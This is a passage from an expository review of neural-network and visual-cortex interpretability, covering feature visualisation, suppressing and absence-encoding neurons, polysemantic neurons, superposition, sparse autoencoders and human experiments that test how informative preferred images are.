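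If the theory is a useful guide to real networks, units that behave more like weighted sums should be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of Inception-V1, an image classifier, using earlier measurements of how well people could interpret each unit. They ran activation maximisation from photographs that strongly excited each unit and measured how much the gradient's direction changed from step to step. For a weighted sum, it wouldn't change at all. Units whose gradient turned less during the first steps were somewhat easier for people to interpret (a correlation of −0.36 between turning and interpretability). How far the whole path strayed from a straight line had no relation to interpretability (a correlation of 0.02). These results support the theory only weakly, and Geirhos and colleagues call them preliminary.

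### Whether a network processes the pictures like photographs

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its synthesised images are misleading, while its responses to photographs hardly change. Few people who study a network have reason to suspect such tampering. A more practical concern is that a network nobody has tampered with may also process synthesised images and photographs differently.

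To check this, the team chose ten of Inception-V1's thousand classes at random and synthesised ten images for each class's output neuron, using the method from *Feature Visualization*. They passed these images and a set of photographs through the network and compared the activations in each layer. If a synthesised image for the "cat" neuron shows the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as a photograph of a cat does, such as units that respond to paws.

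They measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation, which is high when the units that respond most to one image also respond most to the other. They rescaled it for each layer so that 1 is the average similarity of two photographs from the same class, such as two cats, and 0 is the average for photographs from different classes, such as a cat and an aeroplane.

Through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the synthesised images scored close to 0, meaning that a synthesised cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be. The similarity rose in the last third, where some rise is expected because the optimisation aims for a high activation at the output. Two other similarity measures showed the same pattern.

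A synthesised image and a photograph can both strongly excite the same output neuron while exciting largely different units in earlier layers. The parts of the synthesised image that drive the neuron may then differ from the parts that drive it in photographs. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations don't explain how networks process natural images. They recommend always using visualisations together with photographs, and using them to form ideas about a neuron rather than to confirm those ideas.

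The conclusion is broader than the evidence, which covers one network, one way of making the images and ten output neurons. The team chose output neurons because the class each one stands for is known, but researchers mostly use synthesised images to study neurons in the middle layers, where the result could differ. Images made with a stronger prior, such as those from MACO, might also do better because they look more like photographs.

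The comparison also appears to go position by position, since the largest layer alone contributes about 800,000 values per image. It would therefore count an image with the right features in unusual places as dissimilar. Photographs of a class often show one object near the middle, whereas synthesised images tend to scatter pieces of it, so part of the difference may come from layout. An image with a high score can also still be ambiguous. The natural images that activate a neuron most pass the check automatically because they are photographs, but they remain as ambiguous as the bird on the branch.

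### What lowers a response

The units f, g and h never respond less when something appears in the image. Many real neurons do. Take two more units that see the bright spot and the dark disc:

p = e

q = e − d

Both p and q reach their maximum of 1 for a spot without a disc. Adding the disc leaves p at 1 but lowers q to 0. A picture of the spot alone doesn't show this difference, because it looks the same whether the disc would suppress the unit or have no effect.

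Optimising for the image that excites a unit least does separate p from q. For q, this produces a disc without a spot, with an activation of −1. For p, any image without a spot minimises the activation, so the disc may appear in some runs and not in others. The theorems still apply, since they already assume that the observer has the least exciting image, and f and g remain indistinguishable. But seeing what suppresses a neuron can help correct some descriptions suggested by its preferred image alone.

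Suppression is also easy to miss because a neuron's output often can't fall below zero. In many artificial networks, the last step of each neuron's calculation turns negative sums into zero, and a nerve cell can't fire fewer than zero impulses. If a neuron is already silent, an image that suppresses it and an image that doesn't affect it produce the same output. The difference is visible only if the neuron is already active.

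### Suppressing features in visual cortex

Hubel and Wiesel's maps of cells in the cat already marked where light inhibited a cell. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* looks for suppression by whole patterns in natural images. The team recorded from 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4 while macaques looked at series of images, each shown for 120 milliseconds. They built digital twins of the neurons from the responses to thousands of images per session, and kept the neurons whose twins predicted responses well enough, 443 in V1 and 205 in V4.

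The twins then predicted each neuron's response to about 1.2 million photographs. Some neurons, which the paper calls sparse, responded strongly to a few images and barely at all to the rest. Others fired substantially even when the screen was grey, and images moved their firing rate both up and down. The paper separates the two groups by skewness, a measure of how lopsided the distribution of a neuron's responses is, with a cutoff of 2. It acknowledges that neurons fall along a continuum and that the cutoff is a convenience. By this criterion, 315 of the V1 neurons (71%) and 168 of the V4 neurons (82%) were non-sparse. The skewness of the predicted responses correlated only moderately with that of the recorded responses (0.54 in V1 and 0.66 in V4), so the cutoff probably misclassifies some neurons. The recorded values came from only 75 test images in V1 and 150 in V4, which limits how closely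 the two could agree.

For the non-sparse neurons, the team synthesised the most and least exciting images and picked the photographs with the highest and lowest predicted responses. They matched the images for contrast within each neuron's receptive field so that a neuron's least exciting image would not just be a faint one. The paper notes that the matching may be imperfect for neurons that respond to contrast in complicated ways.

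In V1, the most exciting images showed edges and stripes, as expected. The least exciting ones were just as orderly. Some had stripes at right angles to the preferred ones, a well-known form of suppression, but others differed in stripe width, position or texture. The team compared these results with two textbook models of V1 cells. In the model of a simple cell, which is sensitive to the exact position of light and dark, the least exciting images showed the preferred stripes in shifted positions. In the model of a complex cell, which ignores such shifts, the least exciting images had nothing in common. Neither model accounts for these results. In V4, both the most and least exciting images were more elaborate, with curved contours, textures and combinations of colours.

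To check that the images at each extreme resembled each other, the researchers compared computer-rendered images using DreamSim, a model trained to match people's judgements of how similar two images look. For all 168 V4 neurons, the ten most exciting rendered images were more alike than random ones, and so were the ten least exciting. In V1, the most exciting images were more alike than random ones for 293 of the 315 neurons, and the least exciting images were for 281.

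The twins only predict which images suppress a neuron, so the team checked these predictions against recordings from real cells. They used test images that the monkeys had seen many times and looked up each neuron's response to the image its twin had ranked lowest. For non-sparse neurons, that response was usually low and below the firing rate for a grey screen. For sparse neurons, the twin's lowest choice could fall almost anywhere in the recorded ranking, which is expected because these cells have little activity to lose. Independently trained models also agreed on which images were most and least exciting. However, the test set was small, and the team didn't show the monkeys the synthesised least exciting images. They also can't tell from this study whether inhibitory cells act directly on the recorded neurons or the suppression arises earlier.

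The team saw no consistent relation, such as opposite orientations, between a neuron's preferred image and the images that suppressed it, although they judged this by eye and have not yet measured it. The images that most excited or most suppressed one neuron often produced very high or very low responses in other neurons of the same area, including neurons in the other monkey. The image that most excites one neuron may therefore suppress another in the same area.

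The study also gives a rough estimate of how well a neuron's most and least exciting images predict its responses to other images. For each V4 neuron, the team scored about 200,000 computer-rendered images by their similarity to each of these two images, and used the scores to predict the twin's responses. For non-sparse neurons, the scores explained 23% of the variation on average, compared with 4% when the team replaced both images with random ones. Replacing only one of them also made the predictions significantly worse. For sparse neurons, the scores explained 13%, and the least exciting image contributed almost nothing.

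The extremes are informative, but they leave more than three quarters of the variation unexplained. A better measure of similarity would probably reduce that share. The scores did worse in V1 than in V4, even though the twins were more accurate in V1. The team attributes this to DreamSim capturing textures and colours better than the simple features that matter in V1.

The same team found non-sparse neurons with structured least exciting images in three areas of mouse visual cortex. The features differed from those in monkeys, as one would expect from the differences between the two visual systems.

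### Neurons activated by something that is absent

*What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple way for artificial networks to produce the same effect. A neuron needs a negative weight from an earlier neuron that detects some concept, such as a spaniel's snout. It also needs a positive input to keep it active when the snout is absent. This input can be another concept with a positive weight, an average over the previous layer, or a constant added to the sum. The neuron then responds more when the snout is absent than when it is present. If the positive input comes from a detector of setter features, the neuron in effect computes "setter and not spaniel".

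According to the paper, a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding that concept to an image lowers the neuron's activation. Activation maximisation therefore leaves the concept out of the image. An observer who sees a setter in the image cannot tell that the missing snout matters.

Hesse and colleagues demonstrated this by training a tiny network on a task simple enough to inspect completely, which was to decide whether an image of scattered coloured pixels contained a green one. Training gave the output neuron for "no green pixel" a positive weight for red and blue and a negative weight for green. The image patches that excited it most showed red and blue pixels, which appear in every image and so don't indicate whether a green one is present. The green pixel appeared in the patches that excited the neuron least.

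The first of two proposed remedies is to look for images that minimise a neuron's activation as well as those that maximise it. Researchers have to measure the activation before the function that turns negative sums into zero, or all suppressing images will score zero. *Feature Visualization* had already produced such images, but mainly to show a neuron's range. The second remedy uses attribution, a family of methods that score how much each part of an image raised or lowered a given output. Researchers normally run attribution for "setter" on pictures of setters, which don't contain a spaniel's snout. Running it on pictures of other breeds can reveal that the snout lowers the "setter" output.

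The team then tested three networks trained on ImageNet. For each neuron in the last layer before the output stage, they took the 100 photographs that activated it most and pasted a patch of 48 by 48 pixels into a random corner of each. The patch was either random or one of those that had activated the neuron most or least. The table gives the average activations. Each network has its own scale, so only values within a row are comparable.

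| Network | No patch | Random patch | Most exciting patch | Least exciting patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

In the two convolutional networks, VGG19 and ResNet-50, a small patch in a corner removed most of the activation the photograph had produced. The random patches show that covering part of the photograph doesn't explain this. The effect was much smaller in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, for which the team had to measure the lowest activation anywhere in the image instead. Earlier layers of ResNet-50 also showed suppression, most clearly in the first block.

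The least exciting patches had a statistically significant effect, compared with random patches, on all 512 neurons in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 in the transformer. Hesse and colleagues infer that most neurons encode absences. This follows from their broad definition of a concept, which includes any group of patterns that lowers a neuron's activation, whether or not people could name it. The team also chose the patches because they gave the lowest activations, and almost any neuron with negative weights could pass such a test. The results show that suppression is widespread, but not that each neuron responds to the absence of a particular thing people could name.

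Suppression also has a small but measurable effect on the network's answers. The researchers took photographs that ResNet-50 classified correctly, found the neuron that mattered most for each answer, and pasted the eight patches that activated that neuron least around the photograph's border. The answer changed for 84% of the photographs, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch that shows part of another animal also supplies evidence for that animal. When the researchers allowed the patches only to lower activations, the answer changed for 8.2% of the photographs, compared with 3.5% for random patches. Most of the original effect therefore came from what the patches added.

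In a test with photographs of skin lesions, a network kept a hidden fault because the usual correction ignored the effect of a feature's absence. Hesse and colleagues added a colourful patch to every benign lesion in the training set and to none of the malignant ones, and a network trained on these images relied on the patch almost completely. The usual correction penalises the network during training whenever the patch contributes to the answer "benign". With this correction, the network did well on images without patches but recognised only 17% of malignant lesions that had one. It had stopped treating the patch as evidence for "benign" but still treated it as evidence against "malignant". When the researchers also penalised the second effect, the network recognised 43% of these lesions. They describe the bias as successfully removed, because accuracy on images without patches now matched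 that of a network trained without them, at 81%. But the network still missed more than half of the malignant lesions with a patch, so it was probably still using the patch.

To see what kinds of absence ImageNet classifiers use, the team examined neurons in ResNet-50 that mattered for particular classes. They often found that a neuron excited by features of one class was suppressed by features of a similar class. For example, one neuron that supported "Border Collie" responded least to patches showing Leonbergers, another breed of dog. This would help the network make fine distinctions by ruling out close alternatives. However, the evidence is a few examples, and for each picture the researchers selected three of eight patches so that they would show a single concept. For two of the neurons, the paper also prints all eight of the patches that excited them least, and these show several different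 things.

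## When one neuron responds to several different things

The images that excite a neuron can be as varied as the patches that suppress it. *Feature Visualization* shows one neuron in GoogLeNet (also called Inception-V1) that responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. Such a mixture has at least three possible explanations, and the pictures alone often don't show which is right.

### Three explanations for one set of pictures

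The neuron may be multifaceted, meaning it responds to different-looking instances of one concept. A "grocery store" neuron, for example, has to respond to both rows of fruit and a shopfront seen from the car park. The neuron may instead be polysemantic and respond to several unrelated concepts, as the cat, fox and car neuron seems to. Or it may respond to a small feature that different objects share, such as the fur-like texture of the spoon, or the curved edge that Wang and Ponce saw in both the bird and the brown surface.

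These explanations predict different responses to new images. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, describe a neuron in a late layer of CaffeNet whose synthesised image looked like a turtle combined with a scuba diver. The fifteen photographs that activated it most included turtles and divers, but also whales and sharks. The team suggested that "something underwater" might be the best description, but they couldn't rule out that the neuron combined separate things. They tried two attribution methods to find which parts of the input activated the neuron, but neither settled the question.

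Photographs chosen to separate the explanations might do better. The table gives the response that each explanation predicts.

| Test image | One concept: "underwater" | Separate concepts: turtle, diver, whale, shark | Shared feature: blue-green colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coral reef without large animals | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| Turtle on a beach | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| Blue-green wall | Weak | Weak | Strong |

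Real results would probably be less tidy, since a neuron can respond to both turtles and blue-green water. Researchers can look for a shared feature directly by cropping each photograph to the region that drives the neuron. If the crops from a cat and a car look alike, researchers can paste the common pattern onto other objects, or remove it from the cat and the car, and measure the activation again. Failing to find a common pattern is weaker evidence that the neuron is polysemantic, because people may miss the pattern it responds to.

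Whether a neuron counts as multifaceted or polysemantic also depends on which concepts people have. Apples, a cashier and a shopfront belong together only because we have the concept of a grocery store. An output neuron's label provides the concept, but neurons in the middle layers have no labels. With a broad enough concept, such as "things people photograph", any neuron would count as multifaceted. A proposed concept therefore has to predict which new images excite the neuron and which don't.

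### What a single optimisation shows

When a neuron responds to several things, activation maximisation can show only one of them or mix them into one picture, depending on how the neuron combines its inputs. Let r be the amount of red pepper in an image and g the amount of green pepper, each between 0 and 1. Suppose the neuron's activation is the larger of the two, max(r, g). If hill-climbing starts from r = 0.2 and g = 0.1, only changes to r affect the activation, so the image becomes a red pepper. If it starts with more green than red, the image becomes a green pepper. Both images reach the maximum activation of 1, and neither shows the other colour.

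If the activation is the average, (r + g)/2, every step raises both amounts, and the result is a blend. A piece of skin can't be both fully red and fully green, so the optimisation may draw red fragments in one place and green ones in another. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that this happens in real networks and contributes to the odd colours and disconnected parts in many synthesised images.

They also tested starting images that contained two facets. They made a series of eight blends between two very different-looking photographs of the same class, and started activation maximisation from each blend. For ostriches, the results showed either large heads against a blue sky or whole birds on a grassy plain, and seldom a hybrid. For peppers, they blended a stuffed pepper with a cut-open one, but the result resembled neither and looked like a whole pepper. Starting from random noise several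 times doesn't reliably reveal the other facets either. Erhan and colleagues found that most of their runs for a neuron ended in the same pattern.

### Starting from different kinds of photograph

Multifaceted feature visualisation, the method that Nguyen and colleagues proposed, gives each run a different starting image based on photographs:

1. Collect photographs for the neuron. For an output neuron, these are all of the roughly 1,300 training photographs of its class. For a neuron in an earlier layer, they are the 1,000 photographs, out of 50,000, that activate it most.
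2. Run each photograph through the network and record the activations of a whole layer. In the later layers this gives 4,096 numbers per photograph.
3. Compress these numbers to 50 and then to two, so that each photograph becomes a point on a map and photographs with similar activations lie close together.
4. Divide the map into k clusters. The team used k = 10.
5. For each cluster, average the 15 photographs nearest its centre. This gives a blurry image with the typical colours and layout of that cluster.
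6. Run activation maximisation from each blurry image.

For the "bell pepper" neuron, the pictures from the ten runs included a single red pepper on a white background, a group of red peppers, yellow peppers, and green peppers still on the plant. For "movie theater", they included rows of seats and the building's front by day and by night. Neurons in the first two layers had no noticeable facets. From the third layer on, the pictures for one neuron differed, first in rotation and colour and, in later layers, in the number and kind of objects. The team picked these examples by hand.

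The method can miss facets because it can only start from the kinds of photograph in the collection. Someone also has to choose k. If k is too small, one cluster may contain two facets, and the optimisation then starts from an average of both. The team considered this as one explanation for the turtle and diver. The clusters also reflect the activity of a whole layer, so they can separate photographs by differences that don't matter to the neuron. This is a particular concern for output neurons, because step 1 takes every photograph of the class, even those that don't excite the neuron strongly.

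A good starting image doesn't guarantee that the facet survives optimisation. One cluster contained stuffed peppers, but the method didn't produce a proper picture of one. The neuron may ignore stuffing, or whole peppers may be so much more common in training that the optimisation drifts towards them. The picture doesn't show whether the neuron or the search is responsible. In another case, two runs for the same late-layer neuron started from a white photocopier and a truck, and both ended in something like a yellow dog. Anyone who saw only the synthesised images would have missed that the neuron also responds to photocopiers and trucks.

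### Pushing the images apart

*Feature Visualization* describes a simpler method that doesn't need photographs. It makes several images for one neuron at the same time and adds a reward for making them different:

1. Start several images from noise and run them all through the network.
2. For each image, take a layer and calculate how strongly each pair of its channels is active at the same positions: Gᵢⱼ = Σ (activation of channel i × activation of channel j), summed over all positions. The resulting table G, called a Gram matrix, records which patterns occur together but not where they are.
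3. Compare the tables of every pair of images by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two tables are proportional to each other and lower the more they differ.
4. Add up these similarities, put a minus sign in front of the total, and call the result the diversity term, C.
5. Change all the images together so as to raise the sum of their activations plus C, and repeat.

For one GoogLeNet neuron, this produced several kinds of ball. For another, it revealed the cats, foxes and cars. The method doesn't determine whether a neuron's images show facets of one concept, so someone still has to judge that the balls belong together and that the foxes and cars don't.

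The diversity term rewards any difference between the images, including differences that don't affect the neuron. *Feature Visualization* warns that this can add unrelated details, such as eyes, and can divide a concept unnaturally. For example, one might want footballs in one image and golf balls in another, but nothing in the optimisation favours that split. For the dog-fur neuron, images without eyes are still informative if they excite it strongly, but any eyes that do appear may be there because of the diversity term.

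The weight given to C also matters. If it is low, all the images may show the strongest facet, and if it is high, some images may differ from the rest but barely excite the neuron. Reporting each image's activation next to the picture helps readers identify these weak images.

### Three features in two neurons

Superposition is the leading explanation for why polysemantic neurons exist. According to this hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature corresponds to a direction of activity and the directions overlap. In a layer of two neurons, every image produces two activations, which are the coordinates of a point on a plane. A direction is an angle on that plane, and its activation is a weighted sum of the two neurons' activations.

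Suppose the layer represents three features, A, B and C, at 30, 150 and 270 degrees. The first neuron corresponds to the horizontal axis and the second to the vertical axis. The table shows each neuron's activation when only one feature is present at full strength, before any step that sets negative values to zero.

| Feature present | First neuron | Second neuron | Direction at 30° |
|---|---|---|---|
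| A (30°) | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B (150°) | −0.87 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| C (270°) | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

The last column is 0.87 times the first neuron's response plus 0.5 times the second's. For A, this is 0.87 × 0.87 + 0.5 × 0.5, or about 1.

If the effects of features add up, the second neuron's activation is 0.5A + 0.5B − C, where each letter is the strength of a feature from 0 to 1. The image that excites it most therefore contains A and B at full strength and no C. If A is a cat's face and B is a car, the synthesised image is part cat and part car. Few photographs contain both, so the natural images that activate the neuron most would probably be some of cats and some of cars, each producing an activation of about 0.5.

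The first neuron's activation is 0.87A − 0.87B, so its preferred image contains only A. Cars suppress the neuron as strongly as cats excite it, but this image makes it look like a detector for cats alone. The direction at 30 degrees also prefers A alone, because both of the other features lower its activation. Here, studying the direction isolates a feature that the second neuron mixes with another.

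Because the directions overlap, the features interfere with one another. When A and B are both present, the direction at 30 degrees has an activation of 0.5 instead of 1. When all three features are present at full strength, both neurons are at 0, as they would be for a blank image. Superposition therefore works best when few features appear in the same image. With two neurons, three features have to overlap a good deal, but a layer of several hundred neurons has room for many more directions almost at right angles to one another, so each feature interferes only slightly with the rest.

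Choosing a direction at random doesn't solve the problem. *Feature Visualization* reports anecdotally that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than individual neurons do. Researchers need a method for finding the directions that correspond to features, if such directions exist.

### Finding directions by clustering

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, looked for such directions in both artificial networks and brains. To compare directions with neurons on a large scale, they defined an interpretability index as the average similarity between the five images in a collection that most activated a neuron or direction. They measured similarity using an artificial network trained to compare images. A neuron that responds to cats and cars should score low.

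The index needs validation, because similar images aren't necessarily easy to understand. The team used the same similarity measure on a task from an earlier study, in which people saw a neuron's most-activating images and chose which of two new images also excites it. In the earlier layers of ResNet-50, the results matched people's choices moderately well, scoring up to 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was worse in later layers, so the team concentrated on an early layer with 256 neurons, in a version of the network trained on small pictures from ten categories.

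K-means sorts images into K groups according to the activity they produce in the layer, and the centre of each group gives a direction. With K set to 256, to match the number of neurons, the directions scored higher on the index than the neurons did. The directions also made it easier to predict which of two images would give the higher activation, whether the predictions relied on colour, general visual similarity or category labels. The improvement was largest for colour.

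These results fit superposition, but they could have other explanations. K-means groups images that produce similar activity, and images that look alike generally produce similar activity. The images nearest the centre of a group will therefore tend to look alike even if the network never uses the direction of that centre. Klindt and colleagues found a similar gap between directions and neurons in untrained networks, which haven't learned any features from data. Part of the directions' advantage must therefore come from the images or the network's architecture.

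The team also added the activities of pairs of neurons and compared each sum with the more interpretable neuron in the pair. Most sums were less interpretable, but a good fraction were more interpretable. Superposition would produce this effect if adding the neurons cancelled the features they don't share. The effect could also arise when neither neuron is polysemantic. If one neuron responds to red things and the other to round things, the images that most activate their sum would be both red and round, so they would look more alike than the images for either neuron. Anthropic calls this arrangement composition, and distinguishes it from superposition because people use "distributed representation" for both.

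The comparison gave much the same result in the brain. One set of recordings covered 449 sites in the inferotemporal cortex of macaques, with responses to 447 pictures of faces and 932 of other objects. The directions found by K-means were easier to interpret than single sites, and included ones for faces, keyboard keys, round objects and written characters. A second set came from 159 neurons in a face area. An earlier analysis had emphasised how well individual neurons in this set matched separate, interpretable properties of faces, but Klindt and colleagues found that directions tended to match such properties even better.

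They also analysed brain scans of eight people who had each seen at least 9,000 photographs. The directions corresponded better between people and between scanning sessions than the individual measurements did. Each measurement already combines the activity of many neurons, so this is weak evidence about single neurons. Combining many noisy measurements also averages out some of the noise, which would make directions more stable from session to session even without superposition.

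### Comparing neurons and directions with people

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested people in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. They started with 80 neurons from different layers of ResNet-50. For each neuron, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most and used non-negative matrix factorisation to break down its layer's activity into ten directions. This method approximates each photograph's activity by adding a few patterns together, without subtracting any. They kept the direction that was strongest in the most photographs.

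Each participant worked with either neurons or directions. They saw nine images that strongly activated the neuron or direction, nine that hardly activated it, and two new photographs. They had to choose which of the two photographs belonged with the strongly activating images, so guessing would be right half the time.

The second experiment addressed a weakness in this task. A neuron for a detail such as fish scales might have fish among its strongest images and dogs among its weakest, so people can pick the new photograph of a fish without noticing the scales. The team therefore chose weakly activating images, where possible, from the same categories as the strong ones or from related categories. In the third experiment, participants saw synthesised images together with the photographs.

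| Experiment | Correct choices, neurons | Correct choices, directions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard task | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| Categories matched | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| Synthesised images added | 74.1% | 80.0% |

The team had 393 participants after excluding people who failed attention checks or practice trials. The advantage of directions was statistically significant in all three experiments, though only narrowly in the first (p = 0.04), and it grew in deeper layers. With matched categories, participants did much worse on neurons in the deepest group of layers, which suggests that people had partly relied on categories there. But the difference between the first two experiments was not statistically significant, and the matching was only partly successful.

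The advantage is modest, since people already did fairly well with neurons. Participants saw only the dominant one of each neuron's ten directions, so the experiment doesn't show that the other nine are easy to understand. If a neuron responds to cats and cars, a clear direction for cats doesn't explain its response to cars. Colin and colleagues call the task a loose proxy for interpretability, because people can group images correctly without being able to explain why they belong together.

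A 2026 revision of the study replaced the third experiment with one on another network, VGG16, and measured how widely each direction was spread across neurons. Directions were more spread out in ResNet-50 than in VGG16, which Colin and colleagues take as a sign of greater superposition. ResNet-50 was more interpretable than VGG16 when people worked with directions, but comparing neurons obscured this difference. So a ranking of networks by how interpretable their neurons are may partly reflect how their features are distributed across neurons.

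### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, a variant of which supplied the DINOv3 features that Zhou and colleagues visualised, look for many directions at once across a whole layer. They convert the layer's activity e, a list of numbers, into a longer list z, in which each number is the activation of one feature, and then rebuild the original activity as a weighted sum:

e ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

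Each d is the direction that belongs to a feature, and m is larger than the number of neurons. In a basic version, training adjusts the conversion and the directions to minimise

‖e − ê‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

where ê is the rebuilt activity, λ sets how much the second part counts, and no z can be negative. The first part penalises errors in rebuilding the activity. The second penalises using more feature activity than necessary.

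The example with two neurons shows why the second part is needed. When only A is present, the activity is (0.87, 0.5), and a sparse autoencoder with the three correct directions can rebuild it without error as 1 × A. But the three directions add up to zero, so 2 × A + 1 × B + 1 × C gives the same activity. The penalty favours the correct solution because its total feature activity is 1 instead of 4. This works only because the example has few features present at once. Finding the correct solution also doesn't show that people can name A, because training doesn't use human judgements.

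### How interpretable the features are

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) examined whether sparse autoencoders for images find features that people can understand. They trained three types of autoencoder on three image networks and three collections of photographs, making 27 combinations. Each autoencoder had 12,288 features, compared with 384 or 768 numbers in the network's activity. The autoencoders reconstructed this activity well, accounting for 89% to 99% of its variation.

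To measure interpretability, the team adapted a test from research on language models. A captioning program described each of the 16 squares of a photograph. A language model read the captions and a feature's activations for five photographs and wrote a description of the feature. It then used the description to predict the activations for squares in ten other photographs, half of which strongly activated the feature. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. The average score over up to 200 highly active features ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, depending on the combination. Shuffling the captions in one combination reduced the score from 0.35 to about zero, so the test detects something about the features. But captions lose visual detail, and the team acknowledges that the captions or the language model may be responsible for a low score.

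On one network and a collection of bird photographs, the features scored higher than the network's own neurons, at 0.35 compared with 0.28 in the final layer. On a different measure, the monosemanticity score, the neurons scored higher, at 0.060 compared with 0.050. The paper computes this score by multiplying the similarity of two photographs by how strongly each activates the feature, then averaging over all pairs. The score therefore depends heavily on how many photographs activate the feature. A feature that is fully active for 1% of the photographs and inactive for the rest would score about 0.0001 at most, even if those photographs were identical. Low scores are thus poor evidence that sparse features are hard to interpret.

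Chiaburu and colleagues found that the two measures didn't correlate strongly with each other or with standard measures, such as how well the autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activity. They conclude that no single measure is enough. The problem with the monosemanticity score probably explains some of the disagreement, but their conclusion still holds, because an autoencoder can rebuild a layer's activity almost perfectly without its features matching anything people recognise.

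The team also asked people about two of the features most active for the bird photographs. Participants saw five photographs with each square marked as low, medium or high activation, and wrote down what the feature responded to. They then predicted the activation of each square in ten new photographs. Most people named branches for one feature and water for the other, as the language model had.

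The participants disagreed about the details. For the branch feature, some mentioned bark or a particular branching structure, one included the blue background, and another thought the feature might concern the bird's habitat or size. For the water feature, some pointed to ripples and waves and others to colour, and one could see no difference between medium and high activation. The accuracy of their predictions also varied. The correlation with the actual activations averaged 0.51 for branches, with a standard deviation between people of 0.15, and 0.63 for water, with a standard deviation of 0.31. The feature was inactive everywhere in six of the new photographs, and only seven of the 16 participants recognised this for all or nearly all of the six. Those seven had written more detailed descriptions than the others.

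The real disagreement was probably greater, because the team started with 21 participants and excluded those whose descriptions of both features were missing or very vague, such as "I don't know". Two highly active features also can't represent the thousands in an autoencoder. Other studies, including *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), have used different tasks to test how well people understand image features.

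## What people can and cannot tell from preferred images

Most people who looked at the water feature gave it the same name, but some of them predicted its activation in new photographs far better than others. Naming what a neuron responds to therefore seems to be a different skill from predicting its responses. Most experiments on preferred images have tested only prediction, which is easier to score because the network's activation gives the correct answer.

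### Choosing between two photographs

The usual test is the forced-choice task that Colin and colleagues used to compare neurons with directions. Participants see reference images that excite a unit strongly and, in most versions, others that barely excite it. They then pick which of two new photographs excites the unit more, so guessing is right half the time. In many of the experiments, participants also report how confident they are.

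*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) used this task to test how much people learn about the middle layers of Inception-V1 from reference images. These images were either natural or synthesised with the method from *Feature Visualization*. The main experiment had ten participants and a second had 23.

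In the main experiment, participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthesised images and 92% of the time with natural ones. Without any reference images they were close to chance, so the synthesised images did help. But the team had included the natural images only as a baseline and didn't expect them to work better. When participants were right, they were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with natural images.

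Natural images did better in most layers of the network. They also did better for units that *Feature Visualization* had singled out as especially interpretable, which suggests the result isn't due to an unlucky choice of units. People with experience of convolutional networks did no better than people without it.

The second experiment varied the number and kind of reference images. When participants saw one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, they were right 65% of the time if the image was synthesised and 73% of the time if it was natural. Papers often present a unit with a single synthesised image, but participants who saw one in this experiment did only 15 percentage points better than guessing.

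These percentages are closer to an upper limit than to typical performance, because the team made the task easy by taking both new photographs from the extremes of the unit's range. Natural reference images may also help participants answer correctly even when they don't reveal the feature. They come from the same collection as the new photographs and the same end of the unit's range, so participants can often match the kind of object, such as a fish, without noticing the feature, such as its scales. A synthesised image of scales offers less help of this kind. The difference between 82% and 92% therefore shows which images are better for predicting strong responses to photographs, but not which are better for identifying the feature.

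### Covering part of a photograph

Advocates of synthesised images claim that these images separate what causes a neuron's response from what merely appears alongside it. If so, the images should help people predict how removing part of a photograph changes the response. In 2021, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this with a different forced-choice task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*

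In one experiment, researchers took a photograph that strongly excited a unit of Inception-V1 and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. The square was placed where it lowered the unit's activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to say which copy excited the unit more. To answer reliably, they would need to know whether the unit responds to, say, a dog's eye or its whole face.

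The team showed different groups of online participants different strongly activating reference images, and showed one group none. Another group saw natural images with everything blurred except the patch that mattered most, which should have made the task much easier. Two of the researchers also did the task under all five conditions.

| Reference images | Online participants | Two researchers |
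|---|---|---|
| Synthesised | 67% | 69% |
| Natural | 67% | 73% |
| Synthesised and natural | 67% | 68% |
| Natural, blurred except for one patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Reference images of any kind helped people a little, and synthesised images helped no more than the others. People could also do better than chance without knowing anything about the unit. They would have been right about 63% of the time by always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered, or by always choosing the copy in which the square hid the less varied part of the picture, such as a patch of blue sky. People who saw synthesised images did only four percentage points better than these rules.

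Participants who saw synthesised images also agreed less with one another about individual trials. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. It averaged 0.14 for pairs who saw synthesised images and 0.33 for pairs who saw natural ones. One reason may be that people are used to photographs and tend to notice the same things in them, but have no shared habits for interpreting synthesised images.

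The low accuracy partly reflects the difficulty of the task. A square of fixed size can't neatly cover a feature with an irregular shape, and for some photographs the two copies produced similar activations. Participants tended to do better when the activations differed more, and they did very well on a few units, including one that appeared to respond to yellow and black. Synthesised images may therefore contain some causal information, but the experiment shows that people who look at them don't gain the special insight into causes that advocates had claimed.

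### Recognising an object in the picture

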